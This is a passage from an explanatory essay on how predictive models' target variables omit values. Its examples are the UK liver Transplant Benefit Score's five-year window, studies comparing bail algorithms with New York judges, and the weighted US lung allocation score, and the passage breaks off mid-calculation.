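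Passi and Barocas report that the team never explicitly debated the ethics of these choices. Missing data, the price of new data and poor accuracy drove the changes. The two researchers also doubt that the original plan was clearly fairer. Matching people to dealers would have given people with low scores a better chance, but it would have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. The cut-off at 500 excluded people, but it might have led dealers to consider others they had previously ignored.

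This project never produced a working model, but Passi and Barocas saw similar things happen in other projects at the company. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare. These data scientists also built targets from whatever data they had, and replaced a target when it proved too hard to predict. They cared about whether a target measured the right thing, but compromised on this more readily than on accuracy. One would not go ahead with a project unless the model scored at least 0.7 on a standard measure where guessing scores 0.5. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to be strict about accuracy because it is a single number, whereas judging whether a target measures the right thing takes several kinds of evidence.

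One participant's team built a system to mark essays from 1 to 6 and found that the more accurate model never gave a 6. Some students refused to accept this and attempted an essay thirty or more times. The team considered predicting several outcomes at once but found the code too unreliable to use at scale. Making do with existing data can also protect something people value. A data scientist at a maths tutoring company opposed extra tests that would have given him better data, because they would have taken time from pupils' lessons.

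### Comparing many targets at once

A team that can try only one or two targets may never learn what results the others would have given. Software can now train a model for every candidate target and show the results together. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, tested how such software affects people's choices. Their 48 participants were students who had taken a machine-learning course or tutorial, and 33 had applied machine learning to a real problem.

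Participants imagined they worked for a university and wanted to find students whose mental health had suffered during the COVID-19 pandemic. Another version of the task concerned academic performance. Participants had ten yes-or-no survey outcomes, ranging from frequent worry about mental health to frequent hand-washing. They could use one outcome as the target or join two with "or", which gave 55 candidates. For each target they tried, the software trained a model and reported what share of the students who met the target the model identified (its sensitivity).

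Each participant used two of four versions of the software. One made no recommendations, one ranked targets by sensitivity, and one ranked them by relevance to the goal. The fourth listed targets on the frontier between sensitivity and relevance first, and showed both figures. A language model estimated relevance by comparing the target's wording with the goal's.

People who saw no relevance scores chose targets that were easier to predict but scored more than one standard deviation lower on relevance. They did not seem to notice, since participants described their choices as "moderately relevant" whether or not they saw the scores. One participant changed a choice after seeing that other targets had higher sensitivity, then thought of reasons those might be relevant after all.

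The size of the effect is uncertain, because Guo and colleagues measured relevance with the same score that some participants had seen on screen. When they used participants' own judgements of relevance instead, ranking by sensitivity still led to less relevant choices than either version with relevance scores, but the evidence that people favour easily predicted outcomes without any ranking became weaker. The researchers had also picked the outcomes so that relevant ones were harder to predict, so the experiment shows what people do when relevance and accuracy conflict, but not how often they conflict in practice. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might influence experts less than students.

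All 55 targets came from ten outcomes that the survey had already recorded. If students' mental health had suffered in a way the survey didn't ask about, no participant could have chosen a target that captured it. The relevance scores help a little because they compare each target with the stated goal, so low scores for every target would suggest a problem. But they can't reveal a value that is also missing from the goal. Participants who saw the frontier examined about 8.5 targets on average, compared with 14.8 for those with no recommendations. This saves effort but may leave participants less time to consider what is missing from the list.

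In the hospital case, comparing targets did reveal a value that had been left out, because the data for it already existed. The score's maker was already using patients' diagnoses as inputs to its model. The three retrained models scored similarly on the usual measures of performance, and Obermeyer and colleagues saw the large difference between them only when they counted the Black patients each one selected.

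None of the three targets measured how much a patient would gain from the programme, even though that gain was the reason for selecting patients. A very sick patient might gain less from extra appointments than a less sick one. A team that listed its values before opening the data could at least include a blank row for benefit in its comparison of targets. Filling that row would probably require a trial that assigned some places at random.

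## Liver transplants in the United Kingdom: a benefit score that stops at five years

The British system for offering donated livers predicts the right outcome, survival, unlike the model in the US hospital programme, but it counts only the next five years. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS) on 20 March 2018. When a liver becomes available, a computer works out a Transplant Benefit Score for each suitable adult on the national waiting list who has chronic liver disease or liver cancer. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

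Before then, livers went to transplant centres by geographical zone, and each centre chose a patient by estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, 2024). In November 2013 a working group began looking for a system that would minimise deaths on the waiting list and maximise survival from the day a patient joined the list.

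The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes the goals the health service considered. Giving livers to the sickest patients (need) prevents deaths on the list, but those patients may not live as long after the operation. Giving them to the patients who will live longest afterwards (utility) gets the most life from each liver, but more of the sickest die waiting. Benefit, the extra time a transplant adds to a patient's life, combines the two. The working group recommended benefit in November 2014.

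### How the score works

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) defines the score as a patient's estimated five-year survival after a transplant from a specific donor, minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. Both estimates depend on the patient's condition. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood test results and tumour size, and six about the donor.

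Each estimate comes from a statistical model that gives the chance of the patient still being alive at each moment. Adding up those chances over five years, which means taking the area under the survival curve, gives the average time the patient can expect to live within that period. If S_T(t) is the chance of being alive t years from now with the transplant, and S_L(t) is the chance without it, then

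TBS = ∫₀⁵ S_T(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S_L(t) dt.

The result is in days. A patient who is certain to survive five years has a first term of five years, whether they then live one more year or fifty.

The score decides only some offers. Patients whose livers have suddenly failed come first, followed by several other groups, including some children and people who need more than one organ. Livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped are outside the scheme, and transplant centres still choose who gets them.

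Patients with "variant syndromes" also have a separate route. Some of them have symptoms such as constant itching that makes sleep almost impossible, which can ruin a life without shortening it much. A score that counts only survival would tend to rank them low. The computer randomly picks one in ten of the livers that reach this stage and offers it to these patients in order of waiting time. NHS Blood and Transplant bases the one-in-ten share on how many of the people joining the list have variant syndromes. This reserved share works like a limit, so nobody has to decide how much survival time relief from such symptoms is worth.

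### How the window reverses an order

Suppose that two patients are both suitable for the same liver. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived in the next five, with the transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Years lived in the next five, without it | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| **Gain inside the five-year window** | **1.0** | **2.5** |
| Years lived in total, with the transplant | 36 | 18 |
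| Years lived in total, without it | 6 | 3 |
| **Gain over a lifetime** | **30** | **15** |

The score ranks the 60-year-old first, although the 30-year-old would gain twice as many years. Discounting future years at 3.5 per cent a year would have kept the younger patient first. If each patient lived for exactly the total time shown, the discounted gains would be about 15 years for the younger patient and 10 for the older one.

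The five-year window also reduces the influence of utility on the score. The subtraction gives need and utility equal weight, because a day of survival counts the same in both terms. But about 85 per cent of patients live for at least five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with a transplant is about 4.5 years for most groups of patients, as Narayanan, Wang and colleagues note in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* Because utility varies so little between patients, it can hardly affect the ranking. The score therefore mostly measures need, even though the working group chose benefit to take account of both.

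### Why the developers chose five years

The developers wrote that they stopped at five years because five years of follow-up data were "readily available" and longer follow-up was not. They built the waiting-list model from 4,827 people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012, and the transplant model from 3,484 operations in the same years. They extracted the data in mid-2014, so even the earliest patients had been followed for less than nine years.

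Survival on the waiting list is especially hard to predict because once a patient receives a transplant, nobody can observe how long they would have lived without one. Doctors had generally given livers to the sickest patients, so those who left the list for surgery were closer to death than those who stayed. Treating them as ordinary survivors would make waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians corrected for this by giving more weight to the records of similar patients who remained on the list.

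Data on long waits were also scarce, because few patients are still on the list after two years. The statisticians who updated the models had to estimate a typical survival curve partly from other registries. The five-year prediction therefore rests partly on informed assumptions, and a lifetime prediction would need many more. But a five-year limit also involves an assumption about later years, because it values them at zero, as the EPA's total did with lives saved.

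Someone could defend the window as a form of equality, since it values the next five years of everybody's life the same. That would be a reasonable position to put to the public, but the developers gave a different reason.

Narayanan and colleagues treat the five-year window as an example of a general problem. Their earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, argues that using predictions to make decisions about individuals has recurring flaws, and that people should reject the practice in many cases. One flaw is a mismatch between the target and the construct, which is what decision-makers really want to know. According to the paper, they can almost never measure the construct accurately. Here the construct is the life a patient would gain, and the target is survival up to five years.

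They object that public explanations of the score concentrated on its inputs, so a reader could study the whole list of patient and donor characteristics without learning that the score ignores survival beyond five years. But they do not conclude that hospitals should stop using algorithms to allocate livers, since livers are scarce, decisions are urgent, and doctors can predict illness better than courts can predict crime.

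### A warning about age and an error about cancer

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned in an official consultation that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It added that the proposal did not account for the effect of long waits on young people's careers and families. The scheme still adopted the five-year limit. A 2024 paper by the score's developers discussed the score's limitations, including the five-year limit, but according to Narayanan and colleagues, it did not mention that the limit puts younger patients lower on the list.

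The scheme's managers did notice a different fault. The score used one set of models for patients with liver cancer and another for everyone else. Together these implied that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. For about the first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

The waiting-list model for patients with cancer used data from 660 people, and the model for those without cancer used 3,859. The cancer patients' livers were generally working better. Their median bilirubin, which builds up when the liver fails, was 21, compared with 57 for the others. Each model can adjust for such differences within its own group, but neither was built to compare a person with cancer to the same person without it.

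The choice of baseline year for each waiting-list model may have made this worse. The statisticians later found that predicted survival varied greatly with the year they chose. They had used 2006 for most patients and 2009 for those with cancer, and had treated everybody who joined the list after 2012 as if they had joined in the baseline year.

A monitoring committee raised concerns about how few offers cancer patients were getting, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group set up an investigating group that compared 14 simulations. NHS Blood and Transplant introduced new estimates on 4 October 2022. The new models used data from more recent patients and a later baseline period, but they kept the five-year window.

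The simulations' main outcomes were deaths and removals from the list by type of disease, how often a cancer patient ranked first, and total years of life. None of these compared younger patients with older ones. The committee had found the cancer problem because it counted offers by disease, and a similar count by age might have drawn attention to the patient group's warning.

Doctors disagreed about how serious the cancer problem was. Raj and colleagues defended the score in *The Lancet*. According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. In another reply, Qu and Schmelzle pointed out that MELD, the critics' proposed alternative, has its own problems with cancer patients. Both replies give reasons for caution about a simple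 replacement, but neither explains why adding cancer to a patient's record, with nothing else changed, should lengthen their predicted survival.

### What happens when only age changes

Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who had studied the score, built a public web calculator for it with his team. In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, had used the calculator to see the effect of her age, which she could do without understanding the statistics. She had learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service to explain it, she was repeatedly told that she would not understand. Doctors could not override the score, and there was no appeals process.

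Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. A modelling study published in May 2024 tested how much age affects the score. It used the records of 1,808 patients assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit, combined with synthetic data, to calculate the scores patients would get. It also compared the patients on UKELD, an older British measure of liver disease severity.

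| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival after a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 days | 1,317 days |

The older group's median score was nearly twice as high, although the two groups were equally ill by the earlier measure. Some older patients could expect an offer with a UKELD score below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a score above 60, which indicates very urgent disease. This suggests that Trivedi's "impossible" was too strong, but young people often had to become far sicker to get the same priority. The study calculated scores, not deaths, so it cannot show how many young patients died because of the ranking.

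Nearly all of the difference between the groups comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which differs by 598 days. Predicted survival after a transplant differs by only 26 days. The score therefore disadvantages younger patients both because it leaves out the decades they could gain after five years and because its waiting-list model predicts that they will survive much longer without a transplant than older patients with the same UKELD score.

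The prediction of a long wait might be correct. If older patients do die three times as fast, they have a strong claim to go first. But according to the study, limited follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data could make the predictions inaccurate. Extending the window would count the missing decades but would not correct any such errors.

### Evidence in the scheme's favour

Allen and colleagues, several of whom helped to design or run the scheme, compared patients before and after its introduction. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, survival from the time of joining the list improved, and survival after transplants did not get worse. These were the goals set for the working group in 2013, and there is an obvious moral case for putting people at immediate risk of death first. According to the modelling study, death rates also became more equal across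 age groups as livers moved from younger to older patients. Older patients had been worse off under the previous system.

The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports the share of patients who died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list. That share was 10 or 11 per cent before the scheme and has since ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the year. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted part of this period, so a bad year does not prove the score stopped working.

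The effect of the score is also hard to separate from that of national sharing, which began at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the scheme saves lives because it assesses need better, because it moves livers to regions that had too few, or both. If so, the health service could keep much of the improvement with a different score.

More importantly, waiting-list deaths and short-term survival cannot show whether the scheme gives up later years of life. In the invented example, choosing the 60-year-old could reduce deaths on the list this year and still lose 15 years of life overall. The designers compared options partly by the number of life-years each would produce, but such a comparison can count later years only if the models used to make it include them.

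### Quality of life and the 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme and asked patients for their views. Seven patient organisations replied together in April 2025, in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease typically diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties. The groups acknowledged that fewer people were dying on the waiting list. They asked NHS Blood and Transplant to consider giving more weight to life gained after the first five years, now that more data existed, and to include quality of life.

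One patient who had waited more than three years described being too ill to work or do anything except nap on the sofa: "I wasn't living; I was existing." The score counts such a year as a full year of survival. Worse, it subtracts survival without a transplant, so a patient who is likely to survive many more years in this condition gets a lower score.

Transplant centres can sometimes help patients whom the score disadvantages by giving them livers that fall outside the scheme. PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for some of its members. However, livers from donors whose hearts stopped are about twice as likely to fail after the transplant, so patients who depend on them may have to accept a greater risk.

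The review committee presented draft recommendations to patients in September 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to the draft, describes the main ones:

- The new score should focus on need, and measure it with more than the risk of death. It could include quality of life and clinical factors that UKELD leaves out.
- It should not use age as an unadjusted variable.
- Patients should have a way to appeal against their priority, and the service should introduce this immediately.
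- A calculator should let patients and others work out a priority score.
- Patients with cancer and variant syndromes should join a single system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses.

The extra points would make the scheme more like the US approach for lungs, which adds up points for several goals. They would also require someone to decide openly how much each diagnosis should count. The committee acknowledged that no well-tested measure of quality of life exists for this purpose. Narayanan and colleagues also warn that adjusting years of life for their quality can give disabled people lower priority.

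Removing age from the model would help younger patients, but the score would still leave out survival beyond five years. The two patients in the example might tie if their other test results were the same, even though one stands to gain 30 years and the other 15. Narayanan and colleagues prefer to collect better data, or to adjust the algorithm so that recipients' ages match what society considers fair. They accept that removing age would be easier to defend to the public.

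A score focused on need would also stop trying to count the years gained after a transplant. In practice this may change less than it seems to, since the existing score hardly counts them. But it would make the choice visible, so people who think a young patient's extra decades should matter could argue against the stated goal without first having to discover a time limit inside a formula.

PSC Support welcomed the recommendations but worried about delays, because the scheme's managers had still not made changes they agreed to more than five years earlier. In November 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians were still examining what the recommendations would do, according to its *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). The next month its medical director for transplantation, Derek Manas, announced in his *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) that the committee had finished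 its review and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work of putting it into practice. Rowe, a liver specialist in Leeds, had co-written criticism of the score in *The Lancet* in 2023. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in June 2026, still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use.

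## Bail decisions in New York: an algorithm with one aim and judges with several

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides at a bail hearing whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Any risk score is only advice to the judge, whereas British doctors could not override the liver score. The judge can release the person on a promise to return, refuse release, or set money bail, a sum the defendant must put up to go free. The average stay in a New York City jail is about two months. Jail can strain families, make a guilty verdict more likely and reduce a person's chances of work afterwards.

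Bail looks well suited to a predictive model because the law gives judges a narrow question. In most of the United States, judges have to consider whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. New York law told them to consider only the risk of a missed court date. Judges could treat a job or a family as evidence about that risk, but not as a reason for mercy. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked whether a model could predict this risk better than New York's judges did.

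### Learning from the defendants judges released

The study, which first appeared as a working paper in 2017, covers 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. The researchers set aside about 203,000 cases for a final check, trained the model on four fifths of the rest and tested it on the remaining fifth. The model adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs were the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including earlier missed court dates, but not race.

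The algorithm predicted whether a released defendant would miss a court date. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for missed court dates in its New York results, so the 24.7 per cent cut in crime in its abstract is a cut in missed court dates.

Judges released 73.6 per cent of defendants, and 15.2 per cent of those released missed a court date. They released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56.3 per cent of those released from this group missed a court date.

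A fair comparison is harder than these figures suggest, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose judges jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo, but the records don't mention tattoos. The young people they release will then be safer than the ones they jail, and a model trained on the released group will underestimate the danger of releasing the others. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem.

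Court records can't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers used differences between judges. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so judges in the same courthouse get similar defendants on average. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the strictest fifth released 22.3 percentage points fewer. The researchers started with the people whom the lenient judges had released and used the model to pick which of them would have been jailed, until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter group. All of these people had gone free, so the records show what each of them did.

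The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth, and had 9.9 per cent fewer missed court dates. If they had jailed the same number of extra people in order of the model's predicted risk, starting with the highest, missed court dates would have fallen by 20.1 per cent. They could also have achieved the same 9.9 per cent reduction by jailing only 2.8 percentage points more defendants. The extra people jailed under the model would all have come from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, compared with only a third of the extra people the judges jailed.

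This comparison would make the model look better than it is if lenient judges were unusually good at spotting danger that the records miss. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on defendants released by lenient judges and used it to predict how defendants released by stricter judges would behave. If the lenient judges had this skill, the model would have underestimated the risk, but its predictions were about right.

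The main estimates come from a simulation in which the model also releases some of the people judges had jailed. It assumes that these people would have behaved like similar defendants whom judges released. Missed court dates would fall by 24.7 per cent if the number of people in jail stayed the same, or the jailing rate would fall by 41.9 per cent if the number of missed dates stayed the same. Even if everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court, 58 per cent of the first reduction and 44 per cent of the second would remain. The simulation also assumes that judges always follow the model, so it estimates the potential gain rather than what a real tool would achieve.

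### Omitted payoff bias

These results all measure judges by missed court dates and the number of people in jail, but judges may care about other things too. Omitted payoff bias is the error of concluding that a model makes better decisions than a person because it does better on one objective, when the person also had other objectives that the comparison leaves out.

Suppose a judge sees 400 defendants and has to jail 100 of them. These figures are invented.

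| Group | Defendants | Would miss court if released | Sole carer of a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50% | Yes |
| B | 100 | 40% | No |
| C | 200 | 5% | No |

Suppose a model that predicts missed court dates recommends jailing group A. Groups B and C then miss 40 and 10 dates, or 50 in all. A judge jails group B instead, and groups A and C miss 60. Following the model leads to a sixth fewer missed dates without jailing more people. But it also jails 100 people who were looking after a child alone, while the judge jails none. The judge's choice is better if keeping one of these carers at home is worth more than preventing a tenth of a missed court date.

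The number of people in jail doesn't show the difference, because it treats every detention as equally harmful. A better target wouldn't help either. The US hospital programme used cost as a proxy for need, but this model already predicts exactly what the law requires judges to assess, and the comparison still misleads anyone who cares about the children.

Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail because they expected the algorithm to leave out few of the things judges care about in those decisions. They say the same exercise would be foolish for sentencing, where a judge also weighs deterrence, retribution and remorse, which no dataset measures.

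### Which other aims the researchers could test

New York judges might have been trying to prevent violence, whatever the law said, so the researchers checked how their model would affect other outcomes if it released the same share of defendants as the judges did. Re-arrests would fall by 11.1 per cent, re-arrests for violent crimes by 15 per cent, and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3 per cent. People who miss court also tend to get arrested again, so a model trained to predict missed court dates also helps reduce re-arrests. A model trained directly on murder, rape and robbery would cut re-arrests for those crimes by 57.3 per cent and still lead to fewer missed court dates than the judges' decisions did.

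The pattern also held outside New York. In data on 151,461 people facing felony charges in 40 large urban counties, a model trained on missed court dates and re-arrests together could reduce them by 18.8 per cent without jailing more people.

Judges might also have been trying to limit racial disparities. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9 per cent of the people judges jailed, and would have made up 90.1 per cent under the unmodified model. The researchers then ranked defendants by risk within each racial and ethnic group, and had the model stop jailing Black and Hispanic defendants once it had jailed as many as the judges did. This kept almost all of the gain. A stricter version kept each group's share of the jail population no higher than its share of all defendants, and still produced fewer missed court dates than the judges. The model needed information about race to meet these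 limits, but not to predict risk.

These are good tests, and they make it unlikely that concern about violence or the racial make-up of the jail explains the judges' poor results. They work because the data contain the outcomes they measure. The data did not record whether a defendant had a job or a family, so no similar test could check whether judges were trying to protect either. The judges knew more than the data recorded, since they received a six-item checklist that included whether the defendant worked or studied full time and expected anyone to come to court in support.

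Kleinberg and colleagues offer indirect evidence about aims like these from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Sixteen judges handled 1,920 cases, and half the judges, chosen at random, received guidelines that drew on statistical predictions. Those judges moved their decisions towards the guidelines. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the judges would have ignored the advice if they had already been balancing risk against jobs and families correctly.

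### When a recommendation changes the judge's own risks

That argument assumes judges follow advice only because it gives them new information. Albright tested this assumption in Kentucky, where judges could already see a defendant's predicted risk. In June 2011, a new policy began recommending no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The policy did not change how risk was calculated, and it made no such recommendation for high-risk defendants.

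In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases. The policy increased decisions not to set money bail by 50 per cent. Some of that increase could have come from the predictions, because the policy also required judges to consider them and some may not have done so before. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the cut-off for high risk.

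A simpler check covered people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. A score gives a judge almost no new information about them, yet lenient decisions in their cases rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright attributes the result to judges' fear of blame. If a judge frees someone who then commits a crime, an official recommendation to release that person means the judge doesn't carry all the responsibility. On this explanation, fear of blame is another omitted payoff, though few people would want to protect it. The result also weakens the Philadelphia test, because judges there may have followed the guidelines for protection from blame, whether or not their earlier decisions had been mistaken.

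### Judges who override a score

Judges who override a recommendation may be doing so to account for a value the score leaves out. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) measured the effect of such overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges often overrode the recommendation for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

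The researchers compared each judge's misconduct rate with the algorithm's at the same release rate, where misconduct meant missing court or being arrested for a new crime. If a judge overrides the algorithm only to release more people, and agrees with it about who is riskiest, the two misconduct rates will be the same, so those overrides don't count against the judge. To estimate what would have happened to people the algorithm would release but the judge jailed, the researchers extrapolated from judges with different release rates.

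Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to override. The 10 per cent who beat the algorithm had similar politics and experience to their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker judges widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, so these judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness. But the researchers assume they know the judges' aims. A judge who released a parent and jailed a safer defendant instead would raise misconduct at the same release rate and count as unskilled. The researchers respond that the law forbids judges to pursue other aims. That is a reason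 to call such a decision improper, but it doesn't show that the judge misjudged the risk.

The paper's best evidence of error comes from a different test. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges were much more likely to jail low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. The stronger judges mostly ignored it. It is hard to think of a value that would justify jailing someone because of a stranger's arrest.

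### Telling a different aim from a mistake

In the invented example, a judge who cares about children jails group B. A judge who wrongly believes that parents always turn up to court makes the same choice. So does a judge who is prejudiced against people of one race, if most of group B is of that race. All three judges make the same decisions, so the number of missed court dates is also the same.

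There is independent evidence of both error and prejudice in judges' decisions. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021), by Ludwig and Mullainathan, who also worked on the New York study, cites research in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 per cent longer after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2021), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull compared Black and white defendants in New York City after accounting for differences in their average risk of misconduct. They attribute two thirds of the gap in release rates to the judges' decisions, and find signs of both racial bias and statistical discrimination (using race as a clue to risk). Yet Ludwig and Mullainathan also warn that the outcomes given to algorithms often represent judges' goals poorly.

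Kleinberg and colleagues tried to show directly that judges make errors by training a second model to predict, from the recorded facts, whether a judge would jail a defendant. When this model chose the second most lenient group's extra detentions, missed court dates fell by 13.4 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent when the judges chose them. The researchers conclude that judges reacted to unrecorded things, such as a defendant's manner in court, that told them little about risk. But the model would also do better if the unrecorded things were jobs and sick relatives, because counting only missed court dates can't distinguish mercy towards a carer from error.

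*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2021) shows when judges' decisions can reveal whether they mispredicted risk or had other aims. If every recorded trait of a defendant might matter to a judge for its own sake, no pattern of decisions can prove a prediction mistake. Researchers can test for mistakes only if they assume that some traits matter to the judge solely as evidence of risk.

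For example, a researcher might allow that a judge treats races differently out of prejudice, but assume that earlier missed court dates matter only for prediction. The researcher then compares groups of defendants of the same race, looking for a group the judge released that missed court more often than a group the judge jailed could have if released. The upper limit for the jailed group comes partly from the records of similar defendants who came before more lenient judges. If the researcher finds such a pair, neither prejudice about race nor private information about risk can explain the judge's choices.

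In the example, the test gives different answers about the same decisions, depending on what the researcher assumes. If having a child can matter only as evidence of risk, the judge made a mistake, because group A was riskier than group B and went free. But if the researcher allows that judges may also care about the children, she must compare carers with other carers, and that comparison shows no mistake.

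Under a range of such assumptions, Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of New York judges made systematic mistakes about the risk of a missed court date. The figure is a minimum, so the other judges may also have made such mistakes. The mistakes were concentrated among defendants at very high or very low risk, whom the judges treated as more alike than they were. Rambachan's paper later appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

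Rambachan then simulated replacing those judges with an algorithm. Replacing them only for very high-risk and very low-risk defendants never made the outcome worse, and improved it by up to 20 per cent under the most pessimistic assumptions about the missing data. Replacing them for every defendant could make it up to 25 per cent worse under the same kind of assumptions. The result depended on how much weight the calculation gave to missed court dates compared with detention. It included no other objectives, so it too counted a carer's detention the same as anyone else's.

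## Lung transplants in the United States: one score built from many goals

The United States ranks patients for donated lungs by their Composite Allocation Score, a weighted sum of nine objectives whose weights are public. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national rules for sharing organs, says it approved the score in December 2021 and began using it on 9 March 2023. When lungs become available, a computer scores each suitable patient, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

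The earlier rules sorted patients into 36 groups and worked much like a strict priority order, with distance near the top. Miller's *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (2021), the official proposal for the new score, objects to the sharp boundaries this created. A very sick patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could rank below a healthier one 249 miles away, because a boundary fell at 250. The new score is a weighted sum, so greater urgency can make up for two extra miles.

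### Scoring two patients

The formula is

Score = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + W₉R₉.

Each W is a weight, and the nine weights add up to 100. Each R is the patient's rating, from 0 to 1, on one attribute's rating scale.

Suppose lungs become available from a donor with type O blood, so patients of any blood type can accept them. Ruth has type O blood and Carl has type A. Both are adults, neither has ever donated an organ, and Carl's hospital is closer to the donor. The patients are invented, but the weights and blood type points are from March 2023.

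| Goal and attribute | Maximum points | Ruth (type O) | Carl (type A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 25 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Survival after the transplant | 25 | 19.0 | 20.0 |
| Biology: blood type | 5 | 0.455 | 0.0455 |
| Biology: antibodies against donors | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Biology: height | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Patient access: under 18 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient access: has donated an organ | 5 | 0 | 0 |
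| Placement efficiency (two attributes) | 10 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **33.1** | **36.6** |

Carl gets the first offer. The two efficiency attributes, worth 5 points each, cover travel costs and the other difficulties that distance causes.

The points for waiting-list survival depend on how many of the next 365 days a patient can expect to live without a transplant, about 140 for Ruth and 126 for Carl. If u is the share of the year the patient is expected to lose, the points are 25 × (25ᵘ − 1)/24, which rises more steeply as u grows. Miller argues that the scale should curve because losing a day matters more to someone who can wait four days than to someone who can wait a hundred. The points for survival after the transplant increase in a straight line, because the aim there is to get the most life from each pair of lungs, so every day counts the same.

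The OPTN's lung committee first planned to count one year of survival after the transplant. It extended this to five years after members of the public complained that one year was too short and an analysis found that five-year predictions were about as reliable. Like the British liver score, the lung score doesn't count survival beyond that. The 20 points for children make up for some of this, since the OPTN justifies them partly by children's longer survival. But they also bring back a sharp boundary, because a patient who joins the list at 17 gets all 20 points and one who joins at 18 gets none.

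### How the committee set the weights

In 2020 the committee invited patients, transplant professionals and the public to an exercise about priorities, and 196 people took part. The exercise used the analytic hierarchy process, a form of preference elicitation that turns comparisons between pairs into weights. In the standard version, a participant compares two attributes at a time and rates how many times more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9.

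Suppose a participant considers urgency twice as important as being a child, and being a child three times as important as a short journey. If she also considers urgency six times as important as a short journey, her answers agree, and the weights are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If she says four times, they conflict, and the method finds a compromise. For each attribute, the computer multiplies its three ratios, counting the comparison with itself as 1, and takes the cube root:

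- urgency: 1 × 2 × 4 = 8, which gives 2.00
- being a child: ½ × 1 × 3 = 1.5, which gives 1.14
- short journey: ¼ × ⅓ × 1 = 1/12, which gives 0.44

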